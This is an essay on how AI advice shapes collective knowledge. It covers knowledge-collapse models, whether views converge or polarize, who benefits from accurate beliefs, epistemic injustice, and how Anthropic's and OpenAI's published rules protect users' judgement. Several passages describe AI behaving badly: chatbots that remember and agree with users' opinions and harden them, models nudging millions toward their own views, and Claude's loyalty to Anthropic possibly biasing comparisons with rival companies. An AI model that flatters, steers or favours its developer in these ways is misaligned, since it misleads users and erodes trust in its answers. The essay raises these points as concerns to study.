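In the model, AI advice can also be too accurate for society's long-term good. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could suppress AI advice until knowledge recovers, and then allow it with a limit on its accuracy. This policy would be hard to defend to a patient who got a worse diagnosis because of it. Better ways to publish and share what people learn would protect general knowledge without making AI advice less accurate.

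### Are people really so alike?

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the collapse model consists of identical people who each live for one period, so it has no overlapping generations and nobody whose main purpose is to preserve and pass on knowledge. Human societies have always had such people. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who often devote their later years to helping younger relatives. For example, AI may not reduce the effort of an experienced surgeon who trains others, because she isn't working to get better advice on one patient.

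If even a few people like this kept adding to general knowledge, the stock could not fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they extend their model so that AI systems generate some general knowledge themselves. The extended model fits mathematics better than the basic one, because AI systems can now prove major results and computers can check the proofs.

The objection weakens the prediction of complete collapse more than the prediction of decline. In the extension, more accurate advice still reduces human effort and general knowledge, and the community can still settle at a low level. Experienced teachers will also need to be replaced. A surgeon of 60 learned her skills before AI could give detailed advice. If today's trainees learn less, fewer people may be able to replace her in 30 years. It is uncertain whether they are learning less, as the conflicting colonoscopy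 studies showed.

Differences in preference could also help, because some people enjoy learning for its own sake and would continue even if AI made it unnecessary. However, their knowledge would protect a community only if others had access to it. A country might keep a small group of very knowledgeable people while everyone else knew less, so average knowledge could stay above zero as the gap widened. A model with identical people can't represent this outcome.

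Some evidence supports the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. They also cite a study of Wikipedia in which reading and contributions fell in subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. These studies measured activity rather than knowledge. If somebody had already answered most of the questions that people stopped posting, the community may have lost little.

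### One view or separate camps?

In both economic models, a community moves towards a single state of knowledge, but AI might instead divide it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities. If many people rely on a few similar models, they may start to describe problems in the same terms and overlook the same alternatives. But if each person's chatbot remembers their opinions and agrees with them, their beliefs may become firmer and move further from other people's.

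The two can happen together, because people can share a vocabulary and still disagree. The two are also easy to confuse in data. Suppose a country has two equally large groups whose support for a policy averages 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. Everyone then gives an AI system's answer a weight of 0.3. In the table, spread means the standard deviation of people's views.

| Case | Gap between groups | Spread within each group | Spread across the country |
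|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Both groups use a system that answers 50 | 14 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| The groups use systems that answer 30 and 70 | 26 | 10.5 | 16.7 |

Views become less varied across the country in both cases, so researchers who measured only total variety would find homogenization even when the groups had moved apart. They have to measure the gap between groups separately. In the bottom row, each group also has fewer members with moderate or unusual views.

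Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that both effects would be hard to correct because conversations with chatbots are private. A rival can publicly point out that a newspaper has misled its readers, but nobody else sees what a chatbot told one person. They also expect convergence to be weaker in scientific research, where companies have a commercial reason to build models that produce new ideas, and stronger in government offices and regulated industries, which prefer cautious and consistent language.

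They say reinforcement would become a problem for society only if AI replaced or supplemented sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalization were widespread, and companies gained more from keeping users than from correcting them. They acknowledge that a chatbot could instead explain opposing views in terms its user finds persuasive. Earlier fears about social media are another reason to be cautious about predicting harm. Research has found that algorithms had less effect on political separation than people expected, and that people are more divided by politics in their face-to-face networks than online.

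Using different AI systems wouldn't necessarily lead people to different beliefs. Models from rival companies make many of the same factual errors, so two groups using different chatbots could still share a mistake. Their beliefs are more likely to diverge on political questions where developers or training data push models in different directions, as with Chinese and American models' answers about China. Within the United States, most chatbot users in both parties used ChatGPT in early 2026, which limits how far using different systems could have divided them.

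### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The evidence for convergence comes mostly from experiments. In one, AI suggestions made Indian and American writers sound more alike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which writing with a model that favoured one view moved people's own stated views towards it. Experiments like these can't show whether a whole community's beliefs converge over time.

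Spiro looked for convergence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, by testing whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of three language models after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each of 179 questions, the study compared the crowd's forecast from before November with its first forecast from February 2023 or later.

The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But those forecasts also tended to be closer to what eventually happened, so people could have moved that way just by following the news. After Spiro accounted for the true outcomes, the crowd had moved about 2% of the distance towards the models, which was not significantly different from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% away from the models to 7% towards them.

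This is good evidence that AI did not rapidly take over these forecasts, but it does not rule out a small effect, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. The three models came out after early 2023, so their forecasts are only a stand-in for what ChatGPT would have told people at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. People with less experience might respond differently.

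Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, the crowd already tended to err on the same kinds of questions as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, although the comparison used only five categories of question. If so, similar errors in people and AI today don't prove that people got them from AI.

No field study appears to have shown that groups' beliefs moved further apart because they used different AI systems. This would be hard to show because people choose their own systems. If conservatives adopted one chatbot and their views later hardened, their existing politics might explain both the choice of chatbot and the change in views.

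Companies sometimes introduce the same feature at different times in different countries, which gives researchers a better way to measure its effects. If Google extends its AI Overviews to France, for example, researchers could survey people in France and neighbouring countries before and after, and check whether beliefs become more accurate, whether they become less varied, and whether the gaps between French social groups change.

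## Whose beliefs matter most, and whose should count?

Officials, scientists, journalists and AI developers can spread an error further than other people, but many policies fail unless the wider public is well informed too. Influence alone doesn't determine who most deserves help in forming accurate beliefs. A farmer with no influence over policy may still have a strong claim to a correct answer about a pesticide.

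### The case for helping influential people first

A mistaken belief does more damage when the person who holds it makes decisions that affect many people. If a chatbot exaggerates a vaccine's side effects to a shopkeeper, one family may skip the vaccine, but if it misleads a health minister in the same way, the country may order too few doses. A developer's mistaken idea of what makes a good answer can affect everyone who uses the model.

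People also influence each other in private life. After studying the American presidential campaign of 1940, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proposed a two-step flow of communication, in which "opinion leaders" who follow the news closely pass ideas from the media to the people around them. For *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld traced this process among about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. They found opinion leaders at every social level, though higher-status women had more influence in public affairs. Women often asked one person about fashion and another about politics.

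People who get news from chatbots tend to be very interested in news, so others may well ask them about it. Suppose a slanted answer shifts one such person's opinion by 4 points, and she then shifts the opinions of three friends by 2 points each. The total shift is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 points, but a study of chatbot users would measure only her 4.

Later researchers found that most people learn about major events directly from the media, so opinion leaders may matter more for how people interpret news than for whether they hear it. Chatbots could replace some opinion leaders. If people in a town used to ask different well-read relatives and now all ask ChatGPT, they would pick up the same mistakes instead of different ones.

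### Do richer people have more say over policy?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. It compared the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and interest groups with what the government did over the next four years. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five affluent people favoured and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. After Gilens and Page accounted for affluent people and interest groups, middle-income people's preferences had almost no effect of their own.

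If this is right, a shift in affluent Americans' opinions would affect policy more than the same shift in other people's. Affluent Americans also use chatbots more, according to Pew's survey, so they would have both more exposure to AI and more influence on policy.

Critics dispute the result. Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method can greatly underestimate middle-income people's influence, partly because their preferences are so similar to those of the affluent. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Poor people did worse when neither of the other groups agreed with them.

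The critics make a good case that middle-income opinion still matters. Their figures also suggest that AI could affect policy most through errors that rich and middle-income people share, because neither group would then oppose a bad proposal. But all this research measured what people wanted, not whether their beliefs were accurate.

### What experts can't do alone

Some policies work only if nearly everyone cooperates. Preventing measles outbreaks takes vaccination rates of about 95%, so even a perfectly informed health ministry will fail if one parent in ten believes the vaccine is dangerous. Voters also choose who runs the ministry, and enough of them must recognize a mistake before they can remove a government that refuses to admit it.

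The accuracy of elites' beliefs also depends partly on the accuracy of the public's. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes how an organization could become misinformed without adopting a bad AI system itself. Its employees use personal chatbots that confirm what they already think, and because colleagues tend to think alike, nobody at work corrects them. AI systems that serve leaders may also learn from the same polluted public text as the systems everyone else uses.

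The essay distinguishes raising the epistemic floor, by improving everyone's epistemics, from raising the ceiling, by improving the clearest thinking, and leaves open which one good outcomes depend on. The answer probably varies with the decision. During a military crisis, a few officials may have an hour to judge whether a warning is real, and better public understanding comes too late to help. During an epidemic, millions of people decide every day whether to stay at home.

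### Do early gains and losses compound?

Forethought argues that small early differences in how well people form beliefs could grow very large. People who reason well are better at recognizing tools and sources that will improve their reasoning further, while people who reason badly may choose worse ones. AI adds its own feedback, because inaccurate text can become training data for later models, and early chatbots shape what users expect of later ones. Users might stay with an imperfect system just because they trusted it first.

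The essay describes a path for society as a whole, but the same argument applies to groups. Suppose two groups each get 20% of questions wrong. If the first group's error rate falls by a tenth every year and the second's rises by a twentieth, then after ten years the first will be wrong about 7% of the time and the second about 33%.

Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good epistemics reinforcing themselves, and cults that cut members off from critical relatives as an example of bad epistemics doing the same. These examples show that such reinforcement can happen, but not how often, because they leave out early gains and losses that faded. Forethought also describes checks on this process. For example, propaganda has traditionally needed many willing helpers, and people learn to distrust a source that misleads them. Forethought expects AI to weaken both checks by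 replacing the helpers and changing the information environment faster than people adapt.

If gains do compound, giving influential people better tools first carries a risk. Forethought says elites could keep themselves very well informed while deliberately leaving everyone else misinformed, though it doesn't know whether this is more likely than elites becoming misinformed too. A policy of helping leaders first therefore depends on their willingness to share what they learn.

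### A tool that helps experts and harms a minority

In a hypothetical country of a million people, an AI tool raises experts' accuracy by ten percentage points but lowers the accuracy of people who speak a minority language by two points, because it handles their language badly.

| Group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20,000 | 80% | 90% | +200,000 |
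| Language minority | 150,000 | 50% | 48% | −300,000 |
| Everyone else | 830,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

One way to judge an AI tool is by how accurate it makes people's beliefs overall. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Goldman evaluates social practices by whether they lead people to true beliefs, a view he calls veritism. A person scores 1 for believing the truth about a question that interests them, 0 for believing a falsehood, and 0.5 for withholding judgement. A community's score is the average of its members' scores.

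By this measure the tool does harm, because average accuracy falls by 0.1 points. The minority is more than five times as numerous as the experts, so its small losses add up to more than the experts' large gains. But the table doesn't count the knowledge that experts pass on to others. If the 830,000 other people each gained more than 0.12 points from better-informed doctors, teachers and journalists, average accuracy would rise. A gain of 0.12 points is about 1% of the experts' own gain.

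Veritism is right that accuracy matters in itself, and it makes disagreements about a tool partly a matter of measurement. But it also lets enough tiny gains justify almost any loss to a small group. The minority's accuracy could drop from 50% to 20%, and the tool would still meet the veritist standard if enough other people each learned a little.

### Should the least informed come first?

Parfit's priority view holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He was writing about wellbeing, but the principle can extend to accuracy. Suppose the 830,000 others each gain 0.2 points from what experts pass on, which makes the total gain 366,000 points and the minority's loss 300,000. The tool then fails if a point of accuracy counts more than 1.22 times as much for the minority as for other people, so giving the least informed even modest priority is enough to reject it.

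The priority view is also more attractive than strict equality. The gap between experts and the minority grows from 30 points to 42, and the country could narrow it by banning the experts' tool, which would leave everyone less informed. The priority view gives no reason for a ban unless the minority gains something from it.

It is harder to say who is worst off. If the experts are doctors, they may treat minority patients better, and those patients could end up healthier despite knowing slightly less. A patient would reasonably care about both health and knowledge, and knowing less would make it harder to notice a doctor's mistake.

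AI could instead help people in that position. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI could act as an "epistemic leveler" when a layperson consults a doctor, lawyer or broker, by explaining jargon, checking for conflicts of interest and proposing questions to ask. A developer who prioritized the least informed would build that tool in the minority's language first, even if a tool for experts would sell better.

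### Equal standing as knowers

Accuracy scores can miss what Fricker calls epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two main forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads hearers to believe a speaker less than they should, as when a jury disbelieves a Black defendant because of his race. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's example is a woman who left her job because of her boss's advances before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

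Whether the tool wrongs the minority in this sense depends on why their accuracy falls. Fricker distinguishes epistemic injustice from an unfair distribution of goods such as information or education. The loss looks more like unfair distribution if the developer simply had too little text in the language, and more like epistemic injustice if the tool dismisses what minority speakers report about their own villages or replaces their terms with majority ones that mean something different.

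It is debatable whether a language model can commit testimonial injustice, because it may have no prejudice in the human sense. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's ideas in ways that mostly avoid this problem. AI systems can amplify human prejudice in their training data, and people can use them to fabricate testimony that discredits a group. They may also misinterpret experiences that their data hardly covers, or give some groups worse access to knowledge. The minority's lost accuracy would belong in this last category even if nobody intended it.

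In a taxonomy of epistemic injustice in AI, Mollema (2025) argues more broadly that language models treat Western ways of understanding the world as the default while appearing to have no particular viewpoint, and that this gradually erases other communities' concepts. Mollema calls the process "generative hermeneutical erasure". The Diwali essays from the experiment with Indian writers fit this account, but an evening's writing is weak evidence that a community is losing a concept. Showing erasure would require finding people who no longer understand an idea they once did, or children who never learn it.

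On the equal-standing view, a group can also be wronged when nobody's beliefs have become less accurate, such as when it contributes too little to an AI system's training to influence what everyone comes to believe. The view supports giving communities a part in producing knowledge as well as receiving it. *Architecting Trust* proposes, for example, that AI systems help transcribe and document oral traditions. But the view gives little guidance when respect and accuracy conflict. A community's account of its own history may deserve a fair hearing and still contain mistakes, and a chatbot that never questioned it would not treat the community's members as equals.

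### Does diversity make a society wiser?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore argues that including more people makes collective decisions better, because they bring different ways of seeing a problem. When a group averages its members' estimates, a simple identity makes this exact:

**squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates**

Suppose a bridge will cost $100 million and two engineers estimate $90 million and $110 million. Each is off by $10 million, but their average is right. If both adopt an AI estimate of $105 million, each is off by only $5 million, but their average is now off by $5 million too. The squared error of the average equals the engineers' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which is 100 − 100 = 0 before they adopt the AI estimate and 25 − 0 = 25 after.

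On this view, the tool's effect on the minority's independence matters more than its effect on their accuracy. If the two-point loss comes from scattered translation errors, the country keeps most of what the minority adds to its decisions. But if minority speakers start to copy the majority's answers, the country loses a different view of its problems, and this could happen even if their accuracy rose.

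Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that many voters know very little and make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out however many people vote. One alternative he considers is giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. Someone who accepted this argument would welcome the tool because it makes the most knowledgeable people even more knowledgeable, especially if those people also had more votes.

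The identity shows that groups benefit from both accuracy and variety, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Landemore and Brennan. Brennan is right that diversity doesn't protect a group from an error everyone shares, but that applies to experts too, particularly if they all consult the same AI system. The example also shows a problem with testing voters, since a test in the majority language would exclude people whom the tool had just made less informed. Brennan acknowledges that a test would favour advantaged groups, but replies that uninformed voters often fail to vote in their own interests anyway.

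A developer usually has options between releasing the tool everywhere and withdrawing it. It could release the tool to experts and hold back the minority-language version until that version is at least as accurate as the sources its speakers already use. This keeps the experts' gain, avoids the minority's loss and puts no pressure on the minority to adopt the majority's answers. People who value equal standing could still object if the wait had no end date, because excluding a group can also wrong it. The compromise is still better than the original plan on every view here, and it requires the developer to measure accuracy separately in each language before release.

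### Whom do experts hold responsible?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years, including who was most vulnerable to each and who was most responsible for addressing it. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and can then revise their own.

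The experts rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). False information ranked among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, vulnerability combined how much people depend on AI with how badly a failure would harm them. Responsibility combined an actor's duty to lead, its ability to address the risk, and how much it contributes to the harm.

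Two of those three components are ability and causal influence, so developers were likely to score high whatever the experts thought about their moral duties. The experts also disagreed about who bears the most responsibility. One compared developers to social media platforms, which deserve more blame for misinformation than the individual users who share it. Another said governments bear even more responsibility than private companies.

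In other industries, the people most vulnerable to harm are normally not the ones responsible for preventing it. Aircraft passengers, for example, depend on manufacturers and regulators to prevent faults. MIT's researchers point out that enforceable standards and liability give aircraft makers a reason to protect passengers, and that comparable rules for AI are new or absent.

The study is good evidence that specialists don't expect users to protect themselves. But it puts all "AI users" in one category, from a neurologist in Boston to a teenager in Lagos, so the ratings can't show which users most need protection.

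### Two companies' rules on users' judgement

Developers' most direct duty is to their users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how far their models may influence what users think. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Claude is meant to protect users' ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution justifies this partly by scale, since a model that nudges millions of people towards its views could affect society far more than one person could.

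In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention consequences the user may regret, but the user decides whether to send it.

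On political questions, Anthropic tells Claude to give balanced information in neutral language and, by default, not to volunteer its opinions, much like a professional who deals with the public. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, says models should not steer users "with an agenda". OpenAI's 2025 rules also say that a model should give each significant view attention in proportion to its support and the strength of its evidence. This protects users from fringe claims, but it could leave little space for a small community's view of a dispute, even on a question of values that evidence can't settle.

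Mowshowitz sees a deeper difference between the companies, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasizing character and virtue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Anthropic wants Claude itself to care about how society forms its beliefs. OpenAI's approach makes a model more predictable and leaves it less room to impose its own idea of the public good. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more reason to object when a request would mislead people outside the conversation, but also makes users depend more on Claude's judgement.

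That judgement may not be neutral about Anthropic. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises a possible conflict between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to an information environment people can trust. For example, a user who asks Claude to compare Anthropic with its competitors needs an answer unaffected by that loyalty.

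OpenAI's commitments also cover some users better than others. Its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out the use of OpenAI's models for large-scale manipulation in any product. But it promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information only in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that build on the models to provide the same access, but doesn't require them to. People who use the same model through another company's app may therefore have less protection without knowing it.

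Both sets of rules describe how a model should behave, but a model may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. A model could also follow every rule about users' judgement and still be less accurate in Swahili than in English. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in August 2026 on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits. Telling Swahili speakers how accurate the model is in their language would be a useful way to apply that section.

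### What about people who aren't customers?

People who only hear AI's answers second-hand didn't agree to be influenced by them, and they can't rate the answers, so training on user feedback leaves them out. A factory owes its neighbours clean air whether or not they buy its products, and developers plausibly have a similar duty not to pollute what non-users learn. Developers could meet part of this duty by surveying people who live or work with heavy users, and by letting communities report errors about themselves without an account.

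It is less clear that a developer has to serve every country. Lawfare finds it unclear what Claude's constitution means for the average person around the world. This is especially true for people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A company may have good reasons to stay out of a country, such as a government that demands censorship. If it enters, it should tell users what it has changed to comply with local law. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but the rules also allow legal compliance to override principles that localization otherwise could not.

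An AI company has a duty not to harm people even in countries where it has no customers. Its models still describe those countries to the rest of the world, and foreign governments may act on the descriptions. The company therefore owes people in those countries accurate descriptions of them, even if it doesn't owe them access to a chatbot.

Fairness might give developers a stronger duty, because they profit from text that people all over the world wrote. But repaying each language community in proportion to the text it supplied would give English speakers the most and speakers of small languages almost nothing. The better reason to serve speakers of small languages is that they have the fewest other sources. Their need also creates duties for governments and aid donors, who could pay for text collections, accuracy tests and local models that no company expects to profit from.
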